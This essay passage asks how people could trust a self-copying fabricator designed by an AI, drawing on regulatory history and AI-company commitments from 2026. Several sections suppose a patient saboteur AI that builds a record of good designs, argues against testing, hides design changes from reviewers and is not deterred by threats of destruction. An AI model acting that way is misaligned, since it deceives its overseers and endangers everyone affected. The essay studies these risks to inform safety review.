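They were arguing about AI models, but a fabricator that could make cheap weapons would create at least as much pressure. If the leading laboratory is six months ahead and the checks take six years, it can finish a twelfth of them before a rival catches up. It can wait longer only if the rival waits too. A participant in the 2022 LessWrong thread thought a long lead would not help much either, because the prospect of gaining one encourages everyone to go as fast as possible.

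Waiting also means more deaths if the product is good. If artificial blood would save 100,000 people a year, a five-year delay for testing would lead to 500,000 deaths. But a design with a one in 16,000 chance of killing all eight billion people would also kill 500,000 on average, so the tests would be worth the delay if they removed a risk larger than that. This is a strong case for waiting with anything that can copy itself. The case is weaker for a product that can harm only its users, and a dying patient might reasonably accept an untested one. Amodei sees a similar dilemma with AI itself. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree* (2026) quotes him as writing that not building AI deprives humanity of the benefits or leaves it to authoritarian powers, while building it too fast is "reckless".

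By the time an AI offered a fabricator, it would probably have a long record of good work. Suppose people think at first that there is a 10 per cent chance the AI is a saboteur waiting for this opportunity, and it then supplies 200 excellent designs. An honest AI and a patient saboteur would both do that, so the chance is still 10 per cent. The 200 successes are evidence that the AI seldom makes honest mistakes. But after so many of them, anyone who asked for six more years of tests would struggle to persuade investors or patients, especially if the AI was arguing the other side.

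### One careless builder

A hospital that uses faulty artificial blood harms its own patients, and other hospitals can learn from the mistake. A device that copies itself and spreads could harm everyone, including people in countries that had banned it, so safety depends on the least careful group that can build one.

That group need not be reckless. Suppose ten laboratories have the same dangerous design, and each reviews it in good faith with a 10 per cent chance of wrongly passing it. If their mistakes are independent, there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one laboratory builds the device. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse. The remedy is to decide together. If no laboratory may build the device until six of the ten have approved it, the chance of wrongly approving it falls to about one in 7,000, though shared blind spots would raise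 it. The vote protects people only if the outvoted laboratories comply with the result.

Jacobstein (2006), in *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development*, doubts that a ban would be enough, because even one 99.99 per cent effective would leave the technology to the 0.01 per cent who ignored it. He notes that governments can partly control nuclear weapons by controlling uranium and plutonium, whereas a mature fabricator could run on carbon, which is everywhere. He proposes that responsible groups develop defences in advance, something like an immune system against hostile replicators. Developing defences early may be wise, but it also gives careful groups a reason to hurry.

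Agreements to restrict dangerous biological work have sometimes held and sometimes failed. In 1974 leading biologists asked their colleagues to stop certain experiments with recombinant DNA, and the pause held until scientists agreed on precautions the next year. Private companies later submitted their experiments for review under federal guidelines that didn't bind them, which Jacobstein considers a successful precedent. He also notes that massive violations of the Biological Weapons Convention began almost as soon as countries had signed it. It helped the biologists that relatively few laboratories could do the work and that many of them relied on the same funders. Few laboratories might be able to build the first fabricators either, because the work would take rare equipment and skills, but that limit would disappear once fabricators could build other fabricators.

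### Publishing the plans

In May 2013 an American group called Defense Distributed posted files for a plastic pistol that people could make on a 3D printer. Within days the US State Department demanded their removal, but people had already downloaded them more than 100,000 times, and copies stayed on file-sharing sites. The pistol was a poor weapon that needed a separate firing pin and ammunition, whereas a fabricator could make every part of a much better one.

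A company or regulator can recall a product, but not a file that thousands of people have copied. If someone found a flaw in a published fabricator design and announced it, careful owners would stop using their machines, but everyone else would learn what the machine could do. The inventor of Wentworth's fusion generator would be in this position once other people realised it could be turned into a bomb.

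Secrecy also prevents outside experts from finding faults in the plans. Reviewers could compromise by showing the plans to a limited group of specialists on isolated computers and publishing them only after the checks were complete. A leak would become more likely the longer the checks took and the more specialists took part. If each of 100 specialists independently had a 1 per cent chance of leaking the plans in a given year, the chance of keeping them secret for five years would be less than 1 per cent.

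### Threatening the AI

One LessWrong commenter threatened to destroy an AI that supplied a dangerous enough design. The threat would take effect only after the AI had handed over the design, so its value depends on what the AI expects to happen after that.

Suppose honest work is worth 5 points to the AI, successful sabotage 99, and being destroyed 0. If people have a probability p of discovering the sabotage in time, sabotage is worth 99(1 − p) points on average. The threat of destruction deters the AI only if this is less than 5, so p must be above about 95 per cent. If reviewers catch one flaw in three, sabotage is worth 66 points on average.

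To deter the AI, people would have to discover sabotage before the AI got what it wanted. If millions of artificial blood cells opened on the same day, the survivors would discover the sabotage, but their retaliation would come too late to deter it. The AI also might not mind being destroyed. An AI that wanted only staples would lose nothing it cared about if its machines kept making them after it was gone.

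The threat is more promising for an AI that submits many small designs, each of which people can test within weeks. Little is then at stake in any one design, and the AI would lose all its future work if it were caught. But to carry out the threat, the developer would have to be willing to destroy its most valuable product while its rivals kept theirs, perhaps over a flaw that looked like an honest mistake.

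The threat would give even an honest AI a reason to keep quiet if it noticed a dangerous error in a design that people were already using. In aviation, NASA has collected confidential reports of mistakes since 1976, and the US regulator generally waives penalties for pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation. People could similarly promise never to punish an AI for reporting its own errors. That wouldn't stop a saboteur, but it would make honest errors easier to catch.

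Another participant suggested threatening to disconnect the AI unless it explained how to build a trustworthy successor. Someone replied that people wouldn't be able to tell whether the AI's answer was right.

Governments could threaten the people who build too early. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that voluntary pauses can't end the race for advanced AI, but that countries can deter one another by threatening to sabotage any project that aims at dominance. The sabotage could range from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. This threat might discourage a country from rushing to develop an AI that could design fabricators. It would work less well once the design existed, because a laboratory with a desktop fabricator is far harder to find than a large data centre. It could also encourage builders to work in secret, where nobody else could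 check their work.

### How regulators hold back aircraft and drugs

Companies wait years to sell very valuable products when the law requires it. The US Federal Aviation Administration says certifying a new type of aircraft can take five to nine years. A new drug typically spends six to eight years in clinical trials, and the Food and Drug Administration then aims to complete a standard review in about ten months. About nine in ten drugs that enter trials are never approved.

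In 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Under the law of the time, a drug could go on sale after 60 days unless the FDA objected. Frances Kelsey, the medical officer in charge, kept finding the application incomplete, which restarted the 60 days each time. The company pressed her for more than a year. Then doctors abroad discovered that thalidomide caused severe birth defects. It harmed more than 10,000 children worldwide but only a small number in the United States, where the company had given it to doctors as samples. Congress changed the law in 1962 so that silence from the FDA no longer counted as approval.

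That rule would also work well for fabricators. The builder would have to supply the evidence, and the design would stay unbuilt until the reviewers actively approved it, however long they took. Kelsey suspected nerve damage and prevented most of the harm without foreseeing the real danger.

Reviewers need independence as much as time. The FAA approved Boeing's 737 MAX in 2017 after about five years of review. Two of the aircraft crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, because software that relied on a single sensor pushed their noses down. Boeing had made this software more powerful late in development, and some of the officials assessing the aircraft didn't know. The FAA had also delegated much of the assessment to Boeing's own employees. A fabricator's reviewers would be in a worse position if only the AI understood the design and it also decided which changes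 to mention.

During the Covid pandemic, drug makers shortened the wait for vaccines by manufacturing them while the trials were still running, so doses were ready when regulators authorised them. People could likewise prepare a fabricator's enclosure, power supply and feedstock during the review. They couldn't safely build the fabricator itself early, because unlike a vaccine stored in a vial, a sabotaged fabricator might act as soon as it existed.

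Regulators also rely heavily on learning from failures. The painkiller Vioxx was sold from 1999 until 2004, when it was withdrawn after a trial showed that it raised the risk of heart attacks. FDA scientist David Graham and colleagues estimated that it had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 cases of serious heart disease in the United States. The withdrawal was late, but it worked because people stopped taking the pills. ABC News quotes Nick Reese, a former US homeland security official, who would like the AI industry to measure success as airlines do, by the time since the last crash. That is a good standard, but airlines reached it by investigating decades of crashes, and builders of self-copying machines might not survive their first failure.

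### The Foresight guidelines

The only detailed rules written for molecular manufacturing are the Foresight guidelines, which began at a workshop in Monterey, California, in February 1999. The Foresight Institute's 2004 version has 27 statements in three scorecards, for researchers, companies and governments. Users score themselves from 0 to 5 on each statement. Under the guidelines, developers should avoid self-replicating machines except in approved and controlled circumstances, governments should ensure that certified organisations get cheaper insurance, and access to advanced forms of the technology should depend on allowing third-party inspections.

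These are sensible rules, but compliance is voluntary and the scores can mislead. A developer with no security for its replicator designs would get 0 for that statement and could still score 35 out of 40. Jacobstein, who led much of the drafting, hoped the guidelines would eventually become specific enough to enforce by law, with laboratory certificates and random inspections. He also acknowledged that a sophisticated and determined adversary could get around most guidelines and built-in controls.

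None of the 27 statements mentions designs by AI. Those about replicators would apply no matter who designed the machine, so a fabricator designed by an AI would still need approval if it could copy itself. But the guidelines assume that developers understand what they are building, and they rely partly on developers' good judgement. They contain no procedure for reviewing a design whose author may be trying to deceive the developer.

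### What AI companies agreed to in 2026

Under an executive order that Trump signed in June 2026, AI companies can give the government early access to their most capable models. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) reports that the order allows 30 days for review, down from 90 in an earlier version. Companies had wanted 14 days, according to TAG24's *Trump gives government access to powerful AI models with new executive order*. A classified test determines which models qualify. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* notes that the order does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval. In September, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged the president to publish the framework for these reviews.

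The White House accord followed on 29 September. Under it, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX are to monitor their models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent external auditor and report to a committee of the board. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements, though Trump called it morally binding. After a meeting in December, the companies agreed to hire the auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

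Neither arrangement covers the designs that a model produces. Under the accord, as quoted in Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*, companies monitor their models' capabilities and alignment in "areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats". An auditor might therefore notice that a model was learning to design dangerous molecules or tended to deceive people, and either finding would help in deciding whether to trust a fabricator the model designed. But the auditor's job is to assess whether the company's controls work, and nobody is responsible for examining the fabricator.

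Amodei's proposal to give outside evaluators offices, badges and company laptops might help more. Anthropic has committed to it, and OpenAI has said it will do the same. These evaluators could learn of a fabricator design before it left the company, but they would also need the power to stop its release.

Some products would already need approval no matter who designed them. The FDA would have to approve artificial blood cells before an American company could sell them, and the new DNA screening rules apply to a sequence whether a person or an AI wrote it. But no agency licenses fabricators, and a company could build one from its AI's plans the day it received them while complying fully with the accord.
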